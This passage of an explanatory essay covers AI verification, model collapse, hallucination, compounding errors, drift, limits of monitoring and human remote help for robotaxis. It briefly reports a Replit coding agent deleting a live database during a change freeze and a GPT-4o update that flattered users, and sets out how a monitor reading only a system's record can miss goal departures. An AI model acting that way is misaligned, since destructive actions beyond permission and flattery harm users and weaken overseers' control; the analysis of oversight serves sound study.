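Part of the gain comes from having several tries. If the model had a 23.6% chance of solving any given block problem on each attempt, seven independent attempts would solve about 85% of the problems, or fewer if some were harder than others. The 98.2% success rate is therefore good evidence that the feedback helped. For Sokoban, the same calculation gives up to 61%, so repeated attempts alone could explain the 43.6% success rate.

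A verifier of this kind also cannot show that a problem has no solution, because rejecting one plan after another does not prove that no plan exists. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 block problems with impossible goals. It identified 27 as impossible and produced full plans for 54, all of which a verifier would reject.

The claim that language models cannot plan is now out of date. Corrêa (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly created problems, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner. Gemini also remained competitive when the descriptive names in the problems were replaced with meaningless ones. Kambhampati and colleagues had said there was no reason to expect models to be good critics unless they trained on corrections as well as correct answers. Training with verifiable rewards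 provides something close to those corrections, which may explain part of the progress.

The argument for a verifier is still good, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to solve 115 problems and a user needs some way to tell which of its plans will work.

### What happens when models train on their own output?

Developers also train models on text that models have written. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and quality declined, an effect called model collapse. It happens partly because a finite sample leaves out rare things. If a word appears once in every thousand words on average, a random sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample that missed the word would never use it, so models trained on its output could not learn it either.

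Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data when training some of their models, and those models declined less. Li and colleagues note that these models also trained for twice as many passes through the data, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that the cause is throwing away the old data. They analysed a simple case, in which a model fits a straight-line relationship and each new model learns from labels that earlier models produced. If e is the error after the first round, the error after n rounds is:

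Replacing the old data: n × e

Adding to the old data: e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten rounds, replacing the data gives an error of 10e, while adding to it gives about 1.55e. The second figure never exceeds about 1.65e, however many rounds there are, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) points out that this works without anyone separating the real data from the synthetic data, which matters in practice because it is hard to tell which web pages a model wrote.

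*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes, more pessimistically, that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The disagreement is partly about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that error does not keep growing, while *Strong Model Collapse* counts a lasting loss of accuracy as collapse. A model could stay slightly worse without getting worse every generation. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that a fixed share of real data may be sufficient but not necessary to prevent collapse.

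Researchers agree more about the extreme case, in which synthetic data fully replace real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is then inevitable, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the result. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also treats collapse as inevitable without any real data. Li and colleagues warn that quality can still decline if developers keep all the data but train each model on a sample of fixed size.

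These results are a reason to keep old human data, but they do not show that models need a constant supply of new human writing. Developers need new data mainly because the world changes. For example, an archive from 2024 contains no laws passed in 2026. Some new information can come from sensors and experiments instead of writers.

The results also mostly concern unchecked output. A plan that has passed a verifier gives the next model information that the first model lacked, namely that the plan works. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore recommend verified plans as training data.

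### When no program can check the answer

It is much less clear whether verifiable rewards improve work that a program cannot check. Gautam Mukunda of the Yale School of Management discusses where AI does well in a Korea Times opinion piece, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (October 2026). He argues that AI is strongest where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics and coding, and expects it to be weaker at writing and at curing cancer. He does not test this claim in the article.

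Some evidence from 2026 supports him. Stav and colleagues asked two language models to rate how easy it was to check the answers in different reasoning tasks. Self-correction generally helped more on tasks the models rated easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65. It made little difference or did harm on tasks they rated as neither easy to check nor demanding to reason about, such as recommending films. Thezvi's complaint that GPT-6.2 Astra struggles to work out what users want also fits this pattern.

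More encouraging results show that self-correction can help even when a task has no single right answer. Stav and colleagues also used Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several words and many different clues could be good. Four of the five models improved with self-correction, two of them by a statistically significant amount. The fifth, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its clue on about 99% of turns and scored worse.

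None of these experiments isolates the effect of verifiable rewards. A better test would start with two copies of the same model and give only one of them extra training on mathematics and code. People could then judge essays or business advice from both models without knowing which model wrote what.

Mukunda's two examples of weakness also differ in whether the feedback depends on people's taste. A cancer trial may take years, but it eventually shows whether patients lived longer. A eulogy's success depends on whether the mourners find it fitting, so a developer who wants to train a model to write one needs their judgement, or a reward model that has learned to predict it.

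## Why would a trained system need checking for as long as it runs?

Engineers inspect a bridge for as long as it stands because steel rusts. A trained model's parameters do not wear out, so it is less obvious why a model that passed its tests before release would need more checking.

### When the world changes and the model does not

A common answer is model drift, a decline in a system's performance over time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, include it among the reasons people should oversee AI systems in service. The model stays the same, but the cases it handles do not. If x is the input and y is the right answer, the probability of meeting a particular case has two factors:

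P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Either factor can change. P(x) changes when a courier firm starts to carry more heavy parcels, because the mix of inputs is different. P(y | x) changes when a bridge closes and a cross-town delivery takes five hours instead of three, because the same inputs now have a different right answer.

A program that monitors only the inputs, and not y, cannot detect the closed bridge, because the distances, weights and times of day look the same as before. It can also raise false alarms, for example when the firm wins many new customers in a suburb where the model's estimates are already good.

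Detecting the change requires correct answers for recent cases. The courier gets these automatically whenever a driver scans a delivered parcel, so a program can compare them with the estimates. A bank that uses a model to approve five-year loans may wait years to learn which ones go bad. A hospital may need a doctor to read scans again, although a sample is often enough. If a model is still wrong 5% of the time, as it used to be, a random sample of 400 cases would contain about 20 errors, and finding 40 by chance would be very unlikely.

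Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, such as a developer looking for drift across many cases and retraining the model. Drift is a good reason for permanent systemic oversight, but it does not require a person to approve every output. Where correct answers become available without human labeling, software can do most of the monitoring.

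### Same test score, different behaviour

A model can also fail in a setting that its tests never covered. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it could produce many models that score equally well on held-back data but behave differently elsewhere.

Researchers trained the same image-recognition network 50 times, changing only the random starting point. On ordinary photographs held back from training, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted how it would rank on the pixelated ones. A larger network trained on far more pictures did much better on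 the pixelated photographs, but its results still varied more there than on the ordinary ones.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect eye disease caused by diabetes, again with only random differences between them, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The models' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities on all four familiar cameras but differed in reliability on the new one.

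With underspecification, a sound model scores as well as an unsound one, and which one the developers get depends on chance. This differs from a model learning a misleading shortcut because the shortcut works in training. For example, one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink did predict cancer in the training pictures, so ignoring it would have lowered the network's score.

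The remedy is to test again whenever the setting changes, such as when a clinic buys a new camera. This work recurs, but the clinic does not have to check every image between tests. Disagreement between models can also be a warning. Pairs of the 50 networks disagreed on 25% of standard photographs of certain objects, and on 51% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual positions and places. A clinic could therefore run several models and send a doctor the images on which they disagree.

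### Can developers eliminate false statements?

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that some hallucination follows from the ordinary first stage of training, even if the training text contains no errors. The theorem extends an earlier result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

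The proof connects writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and the task is to say which are valid. A language model can take this test by answering "valid" whenever it gives a statement more than a certain probability. In the version without prompts, the theorem is:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

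|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements that the model might plausibly write. δ measures one kind of miscalibration, which means a mismatch between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies. Training on text tends to make δ small. A model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will therefore write false ones too.

Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong just after this stage. The share of facts seen once matters because it estimates how much is missing from the data altogether. The exact bound subtracts some small terms, which brings it to about 18% with 100 million training examples and perfect calibration.

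However, a model can avoid false statements by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer only the questions covered by its calculator and database, decline the rest, and never hallucinate. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have completed just the first stage of training. They say hallucination persists because of tests that reward guessing by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

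They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from guessing is above zero exactly when p, the probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. When t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only above 90% confidence.

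Other researchers are more pessimistic. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model hallucinates on some inputs. The proof counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, even "I don't know" when an answer exists. It is compatible with the result from Kalai and colleagues, whose definition is more useful to a patient who would rather hear no answer than a wrong one. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that hallucination comes from the nature of generative models, not from incentives. For base models, the theorem largely supports this. The disagreement is about how much later training can change.

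Getting a model to decline at the right times is harder than just getting it to decline. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o mini answered all 100 questions for which it had no supporting evidence, then declined them all when told to abstain if it lacked evidence. But declining was the right response to every question, so a program that always declined would also have scored 100%.

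A model also needs some way to detect when it lacks the information to answer. Asking the same question several times can help. When Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. But Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found that methods of detecting hallucinations measure whether answers are consistent, not whether they are correct. If the training text repeated the same false date many times, the model might give that date every time without being flagged.

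Where abstaining works, people can spend their time on the questions the model declines instead of checking everything it writes. Errors that the model makes confidently and consistently still need an outside check.

### Do errors build up?

LeCun argues that language models become unreliable in long answers because each token is another chance to go wrong. If e is the probability that any token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones, then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

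P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer about 1 in 23,000. LeCun accepts that training can reduce the error rate, but says the problem will remain as long as models generate text token by token. His slide, as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, includes the condition "assuming independence of errors".

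Independence is only one of the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, notes that the formula also requires the error rate to be constant and every error to be permanent. Suppose instead that a system which has gone wrong has a probability r of getting back on track at each step. Over a long run, it is on track for this share of the time:

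r / (r + e)

If e is 1% and r is 20%, the share is about 95%, however long the task. Miranda proposes testing whether a model of this kind fits real systems better, but reports no results. The model would fit essay drafts better than surgery, where a later correction may not undo the harm.

The error rate is probably not the same for every token either. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few key tokens account for most errors, such as the one that states whether a contract is valid. Suppose 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a 1% chance of error, and the rest each have a 0.001% chance. The whole answer would have an 81% chance of being correct. That chance still falls as the number of key tokens grows, but much more slowly than LeCun's formula suggests.

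Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a more optimistic conclusion from LeCun's assumptions in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If each step succeeds with probability p, a model can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with overall success rate s. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% therefore lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

They then tested whether p stays constant. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without extended reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, later accuracy fell further. Mistakes made new mistakes more likely, which is worse than LeCun's formula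 assumes.

Reasoning before each answer removed this effect in the Qwen3 models, even when all the earlier totals were wrong. One error therefore need not lead to others, but the experiment did not give credit for repairing an error. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) provides some evidence of repair. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes than older ones, which tended to repeat them.

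Software around the model can also correct errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system asks for each move separately and samples answers until one is k votes ahead of any other. If the right move has probability p and there is only one rival, the vote picks the right move with probability:

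1 / ( 1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ )

If each vote has a 99% chance of being right, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives about 99%. The real system solved the whole puzzle without a mistake. But voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step, so it cannot correct an error that the model makes consistently. The researchers had also already divided the task into steps.

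Some kinds of work cannot be checked step by step. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that an outside verifier slows the growth of errors except when quality depends on the whole output. For example, no one can check halfway through a detective story whether the ending will explain the clues.

The timing of failures within a task also matters. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute the task would take a human. If so, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, but METR found that it was only a quarter to a sixth. According to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since concluded that the risk falls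 as a task goes on.

Zhao shows that time horizons alone cannot settle whether the risk of failure rises, falls or stays constant during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a 50% chance of failure each hour, and the rest are easy, with a 1% chance. About 26% of attempts fail in the first hour. Of those that reach the fifth hour, only about 4% fail during it, because most attempts at hard tasks have already failed. The risk seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Comparing repeated attempts at the same task gives more information. For five leading models in METR's first data release, Zhao found evidence against a constant or falling risk, but this finding depends on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. In the newer release, the answer depends on how METR obtained its human times. Nobody yet knows whether checks should be closer together at the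 start of a long task or near the end.

### What a system's own record cannot show

Li and colleagues look for a reason to check a system that would apply even if it were very capable. In their model, a system works in units, such as one cycle of editing and testing code. It leaves an internal record of everything it can read, including its inputs, outputs and logs. Its goal comes from a "principal", the person or institution with the authority to set it. A monitor reads the record and reports whether the system has departed from that goal.

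The main result has a short proof. Suppose two runs leave the same record, but only one has departed from the goal. The monitor receives the same evidence in both cases, so it must give the same verdict and be wrong about one of them. Adding monitors that read the same record does not help, and neither does making the monitor more intelligent.

Their example is a fabricated citation. A bibliography entry can list plausible authors, a title, a journal and a year even if the paper doesn't exist. Someone who reads only the bibliography can't tell, but a search of the literature can settle it. An audit cited by Li and colleagues found that roughly one in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026 cited nonexistent works.

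They also describe a coding agent that has to update service A but can reach it only through an alias. The alias leads to A in one run and to service B in another. If the agent sees the same responses in both runs, its record cannot show which service it changed. Reliable information about the service's identity would solve the problem.

The proof is sound, but it applies only where two such runs are possible, and designers have to establish that for each system. It also rules out only a monitor that is always right, so one that recognised the usual signs of invented citations might still catch most of them.

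A second result, from Li and colleagues, is that no algorithm can always determine whether a system will keep its goal forever. They imagine a system that simulates another program and switches to a different goal if that program stops. An algorithm that could always predict whether such a system would keep its goal could also determine whether any program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Li and colleagues conclude that people or machines must check systems while they run. This conclusion is too strong if it covers every system, because an algorithm that doesn't work for all programs may still work for many of them. For example, engineers can prove that a simple thermostat controller will never change its goal. Li and colleagues also accept that simulation can settle the question for any fixed number of steps, at least for the idealised systems in their proof.

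### How far apart can the checks be?

Li and colleagues also calculate how far apart their anchors, the points where outside information or authority enters, can be. Suppose each step has at least a probability p of being correct when all the earlier steps were correct. A stretch of L steps is then entirely correct with probability at least pᴸ. If this has to reach a target t:

pᴸ ≥ t

L × ln p ≥ ln t

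L ≤ ln t / ln p

The inequality reverses in the last line because ln p is negative. Rounding down gives the longest stretch that meets the target:

L* = floor( ln t / ln p )

| Reliability per step | Target 50% | Target 90% | Target 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 steps | 2 steps | 0 steps |
| 99% | 68 steps | 10 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 692 steps | 105 steps | 10 steps |

The 50% target is lenient because it allows an even chance of an error before each check. At 95% reliability, even the shortest stretch between checks falls short of a 99% target.

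Checks also have to work. If each one corrects a wrong state with probability at least q and leaves correct work alone, the chance that any of k checks leaves an error behind is at most:

1 − [ pᴸ + (1 − pᴸ) × q ]ᵏ

For 100 steps at 95% reliability each, with a check every 13 steps that has a 99% chance (q) of repairing any errors since the last check, the chance of failure is at most 3.8%. Without checks, the guaranteed chance of getting all 100 steps right is only 0.6%. A single check at the end reduces the upper limit on failure to 1.0%, but that does not make it the better plan. The 3.8% includes errors that a later check might repair, and the 1.0% assumes that the final check can undo a mistake from step 3 as reliably as one from step 99.

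Some mistakes cannot be undone. In 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Li and colleagues therefore recommend a check before any serious irreversible action, regardless of when the next scheduled check is due.

Under the formula, checks can become rarer as systems improve, because L* grows without limit as p approaches 1. But p is hard to know. D'Amour and colleagues showed that reliability can change in a new setting even when the test score does not, and Sinha and colleagues showed that it can fall during a task. A schedule based on last year's measurements could therefore include too few checks.

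### Does the outside information have to come from people?

The missing information can come from a machine. A program can look up a citation in a database, and a sensor can report whether a parcel is on a shelf. The proof also applies to human monitors, so a person who reads only the internal record faces the same limit. A database or sensor can be wrong, and checking it takes more outside information, but the same is true of any source a person consults.

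Li and colleagues accept this and match the kind of check to the task:

- Proof checking and similar work: people review the specification in advance, and checks during the run can approach zero.
- Recommendation and classification: auditors examine samples, using reliable labels.
- Long, open-ended work: checks come at intervals and before irreversible actions, with automatic safeguards where people would react too slowly.
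- Setting goals, such as a research agenda: AI can advise, but the principal decides.
- Decisions that need an answerable person, such as a medical sign-off: someone with enough evidence, time and power to refuse gives the final approval.

A single project can involve several of these. A coding agent's work may need automatic tests, occasional audits and a manager's approval before release.

Li and colleagues call human authority to set and change goals "ineliminable". This follows from their assumptions, not from their mathematics. They consider only AI systems that serve human purposes, and they assume that people or institutions decide those purposes. A system that changed its purposes without permission would no longer fit that description, however good its judgement.

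That is a reasonable rule for governing AI, but it isn't evidence of a limit on machine learning, since a brilliant employee also works towards goals that an employer sets. Authority doesn't require constant attention either. For example, a city council can decide once a year where driverless buses should run and leave everything else to the operator.

### Would models that keep learning need less checking?

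If a changing world causes drift, a model that kept learning might not need people to watch for it. In 2025, the AAAI panel listed the lack of continual learning among the weaknesses of current systems. Much of the updating in 2026 still came through new versions, such as GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Between versions, a model can take in new facts through search and saved notes, as Astra did with notes on unfamiliar games. Because its parameters stay the same, it loses what it learned about a new law, for example, if the notes disappear.

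Changing the parameters is harder because training on new material can damage old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a partial remedy in 2017. They penalised changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks:

loss = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the loss on the new task, θᵢ* is the old value of parameter i, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that parameter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A large λ protects old skills but makes new ones harder to learn. Developers can also mix old examples into the new training data, which means keeping those examples and training on them again.

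Even perfect continual learning would need right answers to learn from. The courier's model could adjust to a closed bridge within days, because every delivery gives it a right answer. But a bank's model learns only whether the people it approved repaid their loans. If it wrongly turns down everyone in a certain trade, it will never get the evidence that would correct it. The bank would have to find that evidence some other way, such as by approving a few of those applicants at random.

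Continual learning also creates a new reason for checking, because the model in use is no longer the one that developers tested. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, after users taught it to post racist messages. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The update's training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI said may have contributed. The update had looked good in OpenAI's automated tests and in trials with a small group of users, so automatically reversing updates that failed those tests would not have stopped it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, but some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

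## How much human help do systems in service receive?

A company may check a system less often than it should, or give it far more help than customers realise. Rodney Brooks thinks human help accounts for much of AI's apparent success. In 2021 Brooks, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, claimed that nearly every successful deployment either has a person somewhere in the loop or works where a blunder costs very little. Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, later expanded on this:

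1. People who see an AI system do one task overestimate what else it can do.
2. Most successful deployments have a person in the loop, whose intelligence makes up for the system's faults.
3. Unless developers restrict where a system works, rare cases will take decades to find and fix.

The person in the second law may be the user, who picks the useful result from a web search or frees a robot vacuum cleaner when it gets stuck. Or the person may work for the company, which hides the help so that the product looks more capable than it is.

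"A person somewhere in the loop" is a loose test, though. Brooks counts at least three people in every food robot delivery: one who loads the robot, the customer who unloads it, and a remote operator who can take over. Only the operator makes up for a weakness in the robot's judgement, since somebody has to load an ordinary van too. To judge Brooks's claim, we need to know how much help people give and what kind.

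### What remote assistants do for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the best-documented case. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time. Its cars drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. About half of the assistants were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

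Brooks wrote that remote staff helped San Francisco's two driverless services "every couple of minutes". In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can only give information and advice, and most of the others described a similar arrangement. Waymo described much less help than Brooks did, telling Markey that nobody watches its cars continuously. The car's software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, and an assistant usually spends a few seconds on it before moving on to another car. The software keeps driving in the meantime, settles most questions before anyone answers, and can reject the advice.

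The companies differ most in whether a remote worker can move the vehicle:

| Company | Usual help | Can a remote worker move the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answers questions, suggests paths | Only by prompting a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph; not used outside training by February 2026 |
| Zoox | Assesses the scene, suggests paths | No |
| Aurora | Gives information and advice | No |
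| May Mobility | Suggests or approves driving choices | No |
| Tesla | Gives advice, changes the path, nudges the car a short distance | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |

Tesla uses human drivers as a safeguard in addition to its remote staff. Brooks wrote in mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, that all its taxis still had a human driver on board or in a car following behind.

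None of the seven self-driving vehicle companies would disclose how often its remote staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The report also casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Remote help can introduce mistakes as well as prevent them. Federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it wrong information.

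### How many cars can one person help?

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi service, which closed in 2024, disclosed more about remote assistance than its rivals did. In 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time, and the company said a session began roughly every four to five miles, as Gizmodo reported. Vogt added that the cars resolved many of these sessions before a person looked at them, according to Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023).

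If a car averages 12 mph in city traffic, it takes 20 to 25 minutes to travel four to five miles, so even Cruise's cars asked for help much less often than every couple of minutes. In January 2026 Brooks gave a lower rate: remote help for driverless taxis is "believed to be every few miles". This is close to Cruise's figure, but he gives no source for it.

The number of cars that one assistant can serve is:

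N = u / (λ × s)

Here λ is the number of requests per car per hour that reach a person, s is the time each one takes in hours, and u is the share of a shift that the assistant can spend on requests. Suppose each car needs a person three times an hour, for 40 seconds each time. Forty seconds is 1/90 of an hour, so each car takes up 3/90, or 3.3%, of an assistant's time. An assistant who never stopped working could serve 30 cars. One who spent 60% of the shift on requests, leaving some time for busy periods, could serve:

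0.6 / (3 × 1/90) = 18 cars

That agrees well with Cruise's practice, since it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 vehicles, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*.

Miles driven are a better guide to assistants' workload than the 43 vehicles per assistant implied by Waymo's February figures, because some of those vehicles are always parked or charging. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 an hour, or 340 for each assistant on duty. If Waymo's cars needed a person every five miles, each assistant would get 68 requests an hour and have 53 seconds for each. Waymo says a typical exchange lasts seconds, so its staff could cope with a rate as high as Cruise's. The low number of assistants therefore doesn't prove that Waymo's cars need less help per mile.

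It does rule out each car getting help every two minutes. With cars travelling at 12 mph, each assistant would receive 850 requests an hour and have about four seconds for each.

The same figures give an upper limit on the average remote help per ride. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Spread over 400,000 rides, that is about 1 minute 46 seconds each, including time spent waiting for requests, whereas a taxi driver is there for the whole journey.

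Waymo also relies on people not counted in this calculation. Customer agents talk to passengers, depot staff clean and charge the cars, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. Their wages affect whether the service makes money, but these jobs don't involve checking the car's driving.

### The San Francisco blackout

Systems can need more human help in an emergency than they do on average. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited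 at junctions for an answer.

Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which seems to count each stoppage as a separate car. It also reports that people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. One member of the city's emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

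The February figures give a rough idea of how quickly this can happen. If Waymo's cars needed a person every five miles for 40 seconds, ordinary requests would keep about 53 of the 70 assistants busy. The other 17 could handle roughly 1,500 more requests an hour. With 800 cars in the blackout, two extra requests per car per hour would exceed that, and the queue would grow.

One request for help can also lead to others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one could depend on moving another first. The formula treats each car's need for help as independent, so it underestimates the staff needed in a traffic jam.

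Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" and said it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars, Fortune (2025) reported. The thousands of successful crossings support his view. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and had not adapted them to a much larger fleet.

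Waymo responded by reducing its cars' need for human help. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the company can now send an instruction to the whole fleet during a regional outage, so that cars do not have to contact an assistant at traffic signals that have lost power. Brooks objects that Waymo is removing a safety feature because it lacked the staff to support it. Waymo has not said how often an assistant had told a car to wait when it was about to go, so we cannot tell whether he is right to worry.

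The blackout supports only part of Brooks's third law. Waymo discovered the problem in a real emergency after years of service, as he would expect. But he also says that fixing each rare case requires a complete AI system more powerful than the one being fixed, because people use general knowledge to handle surprises on the road. Waymo's fix required a message about a power cut rather than such a system. Other situations may be harder to fix this way. Brooks writes that on 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars contributed to hours of gridlock as crowds arrived for fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge.

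### Is help becoming rarer?

Waymo told Markey that improvements to its software have "materially reduced" requests per mile. It withheld the figures as a trade secret, so nobody outside the company can check the claim.

Staffing ratios are the next best evidence. The Chinese company WeRide had 40 vehicles per remote operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, according to Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026). Its rival Pony AI had 20. The fourfold rise probably means WeRide's cars need less help, but operators might also be working harder or answering faster. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide had only three cars per operator. The cars may have needed more help in a new place, or the fleet may have been too small to give the one or two people on duty more cars to look after.

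*Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts Waymo's fleet in October 2026 at around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles. If the company still had 70 assistants on duty, each would cover 57 to 64 vehicles. But it may have hired more since February, especially after San Francisco's supervisors urged it to.

Requests per mile will also fall if cars add empty miles on quiet roads, even when every ride needs as much help as before. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. Companies could avoid this problem by publishing how many minutes per ride assistants spend on requests.

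### Does occasional help count as constant validation?

In 2018 Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and by "driverless" he meant with no human help, including remote help. In 2026 he decided to count services like Waymo's, where a remote worker can intervene, but not those with a safety driver in a front seat. He calls this a "watered down" version and still expects his prediction to hold. Waymo was operating in 15 metropolitan areas by October, according to Herger. That is more than the ten major cities Brooks expected by the end of the year, but far fewer than 50.

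Remote assistance of this kind rescues the car when it needs help but does not constantly validate its driving. An assistant who answers a question every few miles does not check the turns and lane changes in between, so the car has to recognise when it needs help. Brooks saw a Waymo fail to do this outside his house. It tried three times to squeeze past a delivery lorry with a long load hanging off the back, and he had to walk straight at the car to make it back up. He thinks a remote assistant eventually redirected it, but at first the only person correcting it was Brooks, a bystander.

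A fleet needs assistants on duty at all times because nobody knows when the next request will come, although each car uses them only occasionally. Aurora says its lorries would stop safely if an assistant did not respond. If so, the lorries may need a quick answer to finish the journey, but not to stay safe. However, the blackout showed that a stopped vehicle can endanger other people when it blocks an ambulance.

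### Shops and household robots

Amazon's checkout-free shops are the usual example of hidden labour. Cameras and shelf sensors recorded what customers picked up, and the system charged them after they left. In April 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, compared with a target of 50, and that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system. Amazon denied that reviewers watched shoppers live to produce their receipts. It said that staff labelled data to improve the system and checked only a small minority of visits.

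The dates may explain some of this disagreement, since The Information's figure was for 2022 and Amazon replied two years later. Reviewing a recording afterwards is also different from watching live. But 70% is not a small minority, and no independent count has resolved the disagreement. Brooks says, without giving a source, that reviewers spent an hour or more on every customer. At that rate, a thousand people working eight hours a day could review at most 8,000 customers a day, so his figure is probably much too high for a chain of shops.

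If The Information was right, the shops came much closer to constant validation than driverless taxis do, because people checked the system's ordinary work and reviewed most of the sales.

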